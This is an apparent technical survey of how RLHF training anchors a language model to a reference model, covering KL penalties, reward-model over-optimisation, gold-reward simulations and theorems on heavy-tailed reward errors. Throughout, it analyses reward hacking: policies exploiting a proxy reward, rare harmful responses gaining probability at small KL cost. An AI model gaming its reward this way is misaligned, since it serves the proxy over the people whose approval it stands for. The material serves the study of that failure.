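# Anchoring a Language Model to a Reference Model or to Human Judgement: KL Penalties, Elastic Resets and Weight Averaging

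## How a policy drifts, and two ways to hold it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for tasks such as summarising, giving advice and following open-ended instructions, where nobody can write down what makes an answer good but most people can pick the better of two. The training also changes the model in ways its developers do not want. A model can gain reward while its language deteriorates, while it loses other abilities, or while people come to like its answers less, even though the reward is meant to represent their approval.

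There are two kinds of remedy for drift. One is to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. The other is to collect people's judgements of the model's current outputs and use them to correct the reward.

### The training pipeline

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over responses. It starts as a pretrained model, which predicts the next word of text from the internet. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers that people have written, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. RLHF starts from the SFT model.

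Developers first collect comparisons by sampling several responses to the same prompt and asking paid labellers which are better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did this for summaries of Reddit posts and released about 65,000 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, extended the method to general instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, over some 33,000 prompts.

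Next they train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into a probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that these probabilities fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible.

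Finally, the developers optimise the policy against the reward model. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and generates responses to new prompts. The reward model scores these responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. No labeller takes part in this step. The score that training maximises is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for human approval. In other set-ups, a fixed rule or a second language model acting as judge supplies it instead. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for distance from a *reference model*, usually the SFT model.

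### Why the reward model becomes less reliable

Most of the reward model's training data comes from the SFT model, though Ouyang and colleagues also included some responses from later policies. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the SFT model would rarely have given, and the reward model has to score those too.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length to illustrate the problem. If the SFT model's longer responses are always better, a reward model trained on its responses will give longer ones higher scores. Past some point extra length stops helping, but that point lies outside the training data, so the score keeps rising with length. They also report seeing optimised policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

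Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that more labels of the same kind would not fix this. They compare θ°, the reward-model weights that best fit human choices between responses from the SFT model, with θ*, the weights that best fit human choices between responses from the current policy. The two are the same at the first update, because the policy is still the SFT model. Afterwards they generally differ, and θ° can at best fit choices between the current policy's responses as well as θ* does. More comparisons of SFT responses bring the reward model closer to θ°, but even an unlimited number would not close the gap between θ° and θ*.

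The argument assumes only that no setting of the weights reproduces human judgement exactly, so that a close fit in one region reduces accuracy in another. This assumption seems safe, but the argument doesn't estimate how large the gap gets in a real language model. Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism in a toy problem where a response is a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface over that plane. The reward model is a network with four hidden units, which is almost certainly too small to fit the whole surface. Its accuracy is the share of pairs of responses from the current policy that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. As the policy drifts, this accuracy drops quickly, and the true reward rises for a while and then falls.

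### Four kinds of harmful drift

*Drift* is any change from the policy's starting behaviour, and much of it is intended. Harmful drift is the part that people would reject. It comes in four kinds, which need different measurements.

**Language drift** is a policy's loss of fluency, and **alignment tax** is its loss of abilities that the reward does not cover. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) shows language drift in a game where one model translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. Training scored only the final German. With the French–English model frozen, the German had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, of 30.8, and the intermediate English had 36.3. Training both models without a penalty for drift raised the German score to 33.2 but lowered the English score to 29.6.

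The loss of abilities is called the *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks (SQuAD and DROP), on the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag and on French–English translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. This made little difference to how often labellers preferred the model's answers, so the labellers had not been noticing the loss.

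Benchmarks measure lost abilities directly, but only those that somebody thought to test. To measure general command of language, researchers often use perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts human-written text. A perplexity of 30 is roughly equivalent to choosing each next word from 30 equally likely options, so lower is better. In a second experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for completing film reviews in a positive tone. Standard PPO raised the sentiment score from 0.489 to 0.596 and perplexity on real reviews from 32.45 to 33.45. That is a modest loss in the model's ability to predict what people wrote, but the text the model now writes could be much better or much worse than the perplexity score indicates.

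**Exploitation of the proxy reward.** Training finds responses that the reward model scores too highly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual course: the policy at first improves by both the learned (proxy) reward and human preference, then the proxy reward keeps rising while human preference often starts to fall. *Over-optimisation* means further gains in proxy reward that leave human approval flat or falling. A padded, confident answer can still be fluent, so perplexity or a reading-comprehension score may stay the same.

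Gao and colleagues separate two sources of the gap between proxy and true reward. If the proxy equalled the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would partly select outputs whose noise happened to be high, so the true reward would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy. They attribute an actual fall in true reward mainly to the reward model's failures outside its training data. Staying near the training data can help with those failures but does little about noise inside it.

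**Loss of diversity** occurs when the policy concentrates its probability on a few responses. Maximising a score gives the policy no reason to keep producing second-best answers. One of the two purposes Stiennon and colleagues give for their penalty towards the SFT model is to deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode". The collapse can also stop further training, because reinforcement learning needs varied samples to choose between. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, mention this danger for policies that go through several rounds of training without a fresh start. The natural measures of diversity are the entropy of the policy's distribution and the differences between repeated samples for one prompt. Its loss can't be detected from scores for single responses, because a policy that gives every customer the same excellent poem would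 win each comparison.

The policy can also fit its labels faithfully and still move away from what people want, because the labels or the reference model were wrong, incomplete or out of date. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers were not the users who had written the prompts and had to infer what those users meant. The labellers also put helpfulness first when they produced training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a different standard from the one people later applied. Training labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was no single opinion to learn. Keeping the policy close to the SFT model, which serves as the reference, also preserves whatever faults that model has.

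Only new judgements from the relevant people can detect an error in the target. These judgements are usually reported as a human win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the policy's response to a baseline. The win rate has its own weaknesses, such as sensitivity to length. Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation policies had learned to write longer summaries, and controlling for length reduced labellers' preference for them over human-written summaries by about 5%.

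One measure applies to drift in general, harmful or not. The *KL divergence* from the reference model is the average, over responses y that the policy generates, of

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats. At one nat, the policy's responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The figure records how far the policy has moved and leaves open whether the movement was any good. It does not even compare well between training methods. Gao and colleagues set reinforcement learning beside best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a similar amount of optimisation. They also point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to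 reward, which raises the divergence and affects neither the proxy nor the true reward.

### A large reward model in place of the labellers

Tracking over-optimisation closely requires human judgements at many points in many training runs, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore built a simulation that most later studies have adopted. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, called the *gold reward*. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model only to track how the true reward changed.

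The gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

with constants α and β fitted to each proxy. (This β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty, for which the literature uses the same letter.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The curve returns to zero at e times that distance, so a policy that drifts to about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence has lost everything it gained. Larger proxies had a smaller β and almost the same α, which moves the peak outwards and makes it higher.

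The shape also appears without a gold reward model, or even a separate proxy reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, and measures quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The same formula fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

More labels increase true reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of the two terms limits the gain, so beyond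 a certain KL divergence only more labels can increase true reward. Over the range they tested, five hundred times as many comparisons increase √log M by 40%. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The theory assumes that researchers choose which pairs to label in advance, without using what they have learned about the rewards, so it does not cover labels collected on a changing policy.

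The main weakness of all these simulations is that the gold reward is itself a model. Its preferences are fixed, and in the original version its labels contained no noise. Coste and colleagues tried to make the labels more realistic by flipping 25% of them, since human annotators in comparable projects typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time. Random flips imitate inconsistency but not the systematic ways in which people differ or err. Gao and colleagues worry that reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may track a gold model better than it would track people. They also concede that the set-up omits any mismatch between labels and what people intend. Because the gold labels are correct by definition, the simulation cannot reveal a wrong or outdated target. A high gold reward is therefore evidence against exploitation of the proxy, but it provides little evidence about other kinds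 of harmful drift.

### Two sources of information

A reference model preserves the policy's original behaviour, including its fluency, variety and untested abilities, and comparing the policy with it takes no human time. However, it provides no information about whether a new behaviour is better than the old one, so a penalty for distance from the reference treats a better answer and a worse one the same if both are equally improbable under the reference.

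New labels show what people think of the policy's current behaviour. They can expose flaws that the old reward model scored highly, and they can correct mistakes in the old labels. Ackermann and colleagues, who looked for a way to do without new labels, call them costly and time-consuming to collect. New labels also miss problems that the labellers don't notice. For example, the labellers who compared InstructGPT's answers had little chance to see that the model had become worse at reading comprehension.

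## The KL penalty: how it works and what it has been measured to do

The most common way to keep a policy near its starting point is to subtract a charge for distance from its reward. Training then maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over responses y that the policy generates, r is the proxy reward, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a policy that moves ten nats away from the reference pays one point of reward, so the move is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than that. The size of β means nothing apart from the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

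The objective is older than RLHF for language models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, trace it to Jaques and colleagues, who used it on sequence-generation models in 2017, calling it "conservative fine-tuning", and on dialogue in 2019, calling it "KL-control". Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model trained on human preferences in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarisation in 2020. They wanted the penalty to deter collapse onto a single mode and to keep the policy's summaries similar to those their reward model was trained on.

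### The penalty for each token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log ratio that enters the KL divergence is therefore a sum over tokens:

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)],

where y₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens already written. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the reference gives it 0.05. That token adds log 4, or 1.39 nats, and at β = 0.1 it costs 0.14 points of reward. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference does earns a refund, although the average over the policy's own responses can never be negative. Small shifts add up over a long answer. If the policy makes each token of a 100-token answer 10% more probable than the reference does, the log ratio reaches 9.5 nats and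 the whole answer becomes nearly 14,000 times as probable.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the two usual places to apply the KL penalty. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adds it directly to the loss. GRPO is a newer algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

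Methods also differ in how they estimate the KL divergence, and a poor estimate can harm training. GRPO normally estimates it for each token as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This estimate is never negative, and it averages to the KL divergence if the tokens come from the current policy, but in practice they often come from a slightly older copy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also identifies a problem with the estimate's gradient, which raises a token's probability with a weight of u − 1. A token that has become a thousand times rarer than under the reference gets a weight of 999, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. DeepSeek's developers multiply the estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older copy's. The same token then gets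 a weight of log 1000, or about 7, while the two copies are nearly equal. The developers credit the change with more stable convergence.

### The optimal policy

For any one prompt the objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation. Leaving x out of the notation, the problem is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximise

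Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Adding a multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, this rearranges to log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials and normalising gives the optimum:

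π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The objective is concave in π, so this is a maximum and the only one.

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about the odds between two responses, since Z then cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₀) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₀)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₀)) / β).

If one response's reward is β points higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are e (about 2.7) times what they were under the reference. Two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference, and this is how the penalty preserves variety. A response that has zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its reward.

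Substituting π* back into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Since log Z does not depend on the policy, maximising J means minimising KL(π ‖ π*). The reference model, the proxy reward and β determine π* before training begins, so if π* is a bad policy, better optimisation only makes training more likely to reach it.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.30, a plain one with probability 0.699 and an exploit with probability 0.001. The exploit is a response that the reward model badly overrates. The reward model gives the three responses proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 5, while their true values are 1, 0 and −1. The reference model's average true value is 0.30 − 0.001 = 0.299.

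At β = 1, the formula multiplies each reference probability by exp(r):

- good answer: 0.30 × e¹ = 0.815
- plain answer: 0.699 × e⁰ = 0.699
- exploit: 0.001 × e⁵ = 0.148

These add up to Z = 1.663. Dividing each by Z gives shares of 49.0%, 42.0% and 8.9%, so the average true value is 0.490 − 0.089 = 0.401. The same steps give the other rows of the table, using exponents of 0.5 and 2.5 for β = 2, and exponents of 2 and 10 for β = 0.5.

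| | Z | Good | Plain | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 1.206 | 41.0% | 58.0% | 1.0% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 1.663 | 49.0% | 42.0% | 8.9% | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| β = 0.5 | 24.942 | 8.9% | 2.8% | 88.3% | 4.50 | −0.79 | 5.79 |

The true value is almost the same at β = 2 and β = 1 because the weaker penalty produces more good answers but also more exploits, which cancel the benefit. The true value peaks at about 0.43 near β = 1.25. Below about β = 0.85, the policy is worse than the reference model it started from. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

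How much protection a given β provides depends on how rare the exploit is under the reference model. If the reference gave it a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, its share at β = 0.5 would be under 1% and the true value would be about 0.75. The exploit becomes more likely than the good answer once its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the log of the ratio between the good answer's probability and the exploit's under the reference. For the one-in-a-thousand exploit, this happens when 4/β > log 300, or β is below 0.70. Developers can't do this calculation for a real model, because they don't know in advance which exploits exist, how likely the reference is to produce them or how much the reward model overrates them. For some kinds of reward error, even a very small KL divergence provably leaves room for complete failure.

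### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, where the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. In their example, r(y) is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and π* is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Before normalisation, a text that is 90% likely to be inoffensive keeps 90% of its probability under the reference model, and one that is 1% likely keeps 1%. Training is then a form of variational inference, which means searching the distributions that the network can represent for the closest match to the posterior.

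Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts that tie. This would happen even if the reward perfectly recorded human preferences and training explored every possible text, so the collapse is a separate problem from exploitation of a flawed reward. They cite this kind of degeneration in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They also note that methods which minimise a divergence from a target distribution, without any reinforcement learning, give comparable results. They conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty succeeds because of the penalty, not the maximisation of reward.

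That conclusion seems too strong for over-optimisation. The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and the penalty can fail at either step. In the three-response example, the target itself is wrong. At β = 0.5, even perfect inference would put 88% of the policy's probability on the exploit, because the evidence is false. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats the strength of the penalty as a choice about how far to trust the evidence. A weak penalty updates the policy as if the reward were almost certainly true, while a strong one makes the update modest.

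Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain the observation that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. The closed form partly explains this. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the optimum's average reward exceeds the reference's by s · √(2 KL). But this relationship is between the end points of training at different values of β, and a single run need not follow it during training.

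### Penalised runs in a simulation

Gao and colleagues also used their gold-reward simulation to test whether the penalty increases true reward. They fine-tuned GPT-3-series models on InstructGPT's example answers, then optimised these policies with PPO on InstructGPT's prompts. They measured distance as d = √KL because the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy.

The curve d(α − β log d), with fitted constants α and β, described their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty. For best-of-n sampling they found a different one,

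R(d) = d (α − β d),

which peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence of best-of-n has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so even choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves only 5.9 nats from the starting model. The best-of-n curve passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the prediction held. The evidence for the reinforcement learning curve is weaker. They checked it by fitting the early part of each run and extrapolating to the rest, but they had already chosen its form from the full runs. It also can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

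One question behind these averages was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model of 12 million parameters picked the answers. Its pick from 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its pick from 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Its pick from 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would surely disagree, so the gold model's scores can also differ from human judgement.

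"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than expected. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This suggests that how far a policy can safely move from the reference model depends mostly on the reward model. A developer who found that distance for a small policy might be able to reuse it for a larger one trained against the same reward model, though the paper compared only two sizes.

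To test the penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size and varied β. At any KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised run and about the same gold reward. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier and at a lower KL divergence, but it did not move the reward–KL frontier, which is the best gold reward reached at each KL divergence. They compare the penalty to early stopping because a developer could get the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at the right KL divergence.

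The closed form helps to explain this result. Of all policies at a given KL divergence, π* has the highest average *proxy* reward, so a penalised run should gain more proxy reward per nat. The formula doesn't include the true reward. In this experiment the extra proxy reward brought no extra gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs for that reason. The developer still has to choose how far the policy moves from the reference model, whether by setting β or by deciding when to stop training, and in a real project only human judgements can show which distance is best.

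Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Even with no explicit penalty (β = 0), PPO restrains each update relative to a recent copy of the policy, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues don't know why this indirect restraint seems to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. They saw visually similar curves in a second environment, WebGPT, where models learn to answer questions using a web browser, but they did not study that environment systematically.

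The experiment also measured only gold reward, which reveals little about fluency and variety, and Korbak and colleagues base their case for the penalty on those qualities. The two results are therefore compatible. *Conditioning Predictive Models* draws on both and concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a fixed KL divergence, which already acts as an implicit penalty. The experiment's finding also doesn't extend to every kind of anchor. A reference model that is updated during training, or an average of the trained and starting weights, may follow a different frontier.

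### Costs, and the developers who dropped the penalty

The penalty requires the reference model's probability for every token the policy writes, so the reference model has to stay in memory and process each response. Because its weights are frozen, it needs less memory than the policy, which also has to store gradients and optimiser state. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter reference model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics questions on two Nvidia H100 processors, removed the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not fit in memory together.

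Staying close to the reference also almost always means less reward and slower gains. Developers have become less willing to accept this since they began to train heavily on mathematics, code and other tasks where a rule can check the answer. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the theoretical argument. Unlike a reward model trained on the reference policy's responses, a program that checks an answer or counts its length is as accurate far from the reference as near it, so the penalty may be unnecessary and may hold the policy back.

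Several developers of large open models have acted on this view:

- *MiMo* (2025), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, removed the penalty on the grounds that this frees the policy's "full potential" and leaves training stable.
- *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, excluded it from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks without giving a reason.
- *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, cited GLM-4.5 and others for the practice. Its developers wanted less restricted updates and reported that the removal caused neither over-optimisation nor instability.
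- *GLM-5* (2026), the successor to GLM-4.5, removed it from reasoning training to speed up improvement.

These are mostly brief remarks in lists of changes to the algorithm. Two smaller projects ran direct comparisons. *iGRPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of GRPO for reasoning, tried several values of β between 0 and 0.001, found marginal gains from the penalty and set β to zero to save computation. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trained models to solve tasks over many turns, with and without the penalty, and found no noticeable difference in the success rate on the training tasks.

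This is reasonable evidence that the penalty does little for performance on the tasks being trained, but weak evidence about its other purposes. A success rate on those tasks cannot show whether a model has forgotten how to translate or now solves every problem the same way. The argument about exact rewards has the same limit, since a program that checks a mathematical answer does not measure the model's other abilities.

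DeepSeek kept the penalty but varied its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different values of β, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can give better results. DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, tool use and general human preferences in a single stage. Rules determine the reward for reasoning and tool use, while a language model scores the general tasks using a written rubric for each prompt. A policy can exploit such a judge, so a penalty that suits mathematics may be too weak for other tasks.

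Other projects set the penalty so low that it hardly restrains the policy. *Euston* (2026), a project to stop an 8-billion-parameter model from agreeing with false mathematical claims, used β = 0.001. Its reward is 1 if the model's final answer of "True" or "False" matches the label and 0 otherwise. If the closed form applied directly to that reward, training could multiply the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The developers acknowledge that such a low value gives the policy great freedom, so they treat a separate test of the model's general abilities as essential.

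In theory, a tiny β still specifies a varied policy as the target, while a β of zero does not. As β shrinks towards zero with a reward of this kind, π* approaches the reference model restricted to right answers, with each right answer keeping its relative probability. At exactly zero, every way of dividing the probability among right answers is equally good, including always giving the same one. This difference probably doesn't matter in practice, because a weight of 0.001 has very little effect on a run of ordinary length, and measurements of training success would not detect the difference.

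GLM-5 illustrates what can happen after a developer removes the anchor. Its developers train in successive stages, for reasoning, for tasks that require tools and for general conversation, and they acknowledge that this can gradually erode abilities learned earlier. They added a final stage to recover them. The finished models from earlier stages act as teachers, and the policy generates responses to prompts from those teachers' own training sets. In place of a reward, each token receives the score

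log [π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)].

This is the per-token KL penalty with its sign reversed and a teacher as the reference model. GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up reasoning training, but they finish by minimising much the same quantity on its own, with several reference models instead of one.

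## What a small KL divergence does not rule out

The KL divergence is an average over everything the policy writes, so a drastic change to a small share of responses hardly affects it. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million. Training raises this to 1% and scales all the other probabilities down slightly to make room. The KL divergence is then

0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

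Suppose a service answers a million similar prompts a day, and a change in its policy takes it from giving a harmful response about once a day to giving it 10,000 times. That change can move the policy less than half as far from the reference as picking the better of two reference responses, which moves it 0.19 nats.

A modest reward error can outweigh the KL penalty for giving a harmful response more often. Suppose the reference model gives that response one time in a million. Raising its probability to 1% improves the penalized objective whenever the reward model scores it more than 8.2β points above the average of the other responses, where β is the penalty coefficient. With β = 0.1, that is 0.82 points. If all the other responses have equal rewards, an advantage of 13.8β makes the optimal policy give the harmful response half the time. Making the response rarer under the reference helps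 surprisingly little. If it starts at one in a billion, raising it to 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, compared with 0.08 nats from one in a million.

A very small KL divergence can limit how much worse a policy is than the reference. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). If every response has a true value between 0 and 1, the average true value of a policy's responses at 0.082 nats can therefore be at most 0.20 below the reference's. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, so it no longer rules out any loss. The limit on loss also requires values to lie within a known range, which is a strong assumption for responses that do serious harm.

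Testing the reward model on the reference model's responses may not reveal the problem. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple model in which a judge scores ordinary outputs correctly but overrates a rare group of bad ones. Suppose the bad outputs make up 0.1% of the reference model's responses and have a true value of −1 but a score of +1, while good outputs have a value and score of 0. The judge's mean squared error on these responses is only 0.004, and a developer who checks 100 of them has a 90% chance of seeing no bad outputs. Optimising at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 96% of the optimal policy's responses are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose changing which responses people label.

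### Reward errors with heavy tails

In these examples the reward error has a fixed size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors without an upper limit. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and ask how quickly large values become rare under the reference model. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, as t grows, the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e⁻ᵃᵗ for every a > 0. Incomes and financial returns are standard examples, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

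Their first theorem concerns a proxy reward that is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average there. For any such reward, any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each of these responses scores more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

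(c/t) · log [ (c/t) / P(r > t) ],

where P(r > t) is the reference's probability of exceeding t. As t grows, the share c/t shrinks, while the log ratio grows because such responses are rarer under the reference. With a heavy tail the log grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero.

The table shows this calculation for a gain of at least 10 points, first for a heavy tail, P(r > t) = t⁻³, and then for a light tail, P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ.

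| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, rarer and more extreme exploits achieve the same gain with a KL divergence that approaches zero, while with the light tail the divergence stays near 10 nats. The construction also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text and writing a response only appends tokens, so for any chosen distribution over responses, there is a policy that produces it.

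A second theorem covers quantities that are light-tailed under the reference. The average of such a quantity must return to the reference's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. So if the true value is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies very close to the reference have an enormous proxy reward and are no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The catastrophe is that all the benefit of training disappears. A policy could also be far worse than the reference if harm is heavy-tailed, since the first theorem then applies to the harm.

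These theorems show that bad policies exist close to the reference, but training might not reach them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, which could allow real improvement. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target. Training can then raise the proxy reward by using less of the fixed KL divergence for better ordinary answers and more for extreme exploits.

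Light tails give a much better result if the true value and the error are independent of each other, which is a strong assumption. If both are also light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without limit as β goes to zero. When r is the sum of value and error, the factor exp(r/β) in the policy's closed form splits into one factor for the value and one for the error. Because the two are independent, selecting for error does not interfere with selecting for value.

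Real errors are unlikely to be independent in this way, and weaker assumptions that look sufficient can fail. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Reward errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 for responses with true values between −1 and 1, and all other responses have no error. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality. But an extremely high score almost always belongs to a mediocre response with a large positive error, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot raise the average true value much above 1.

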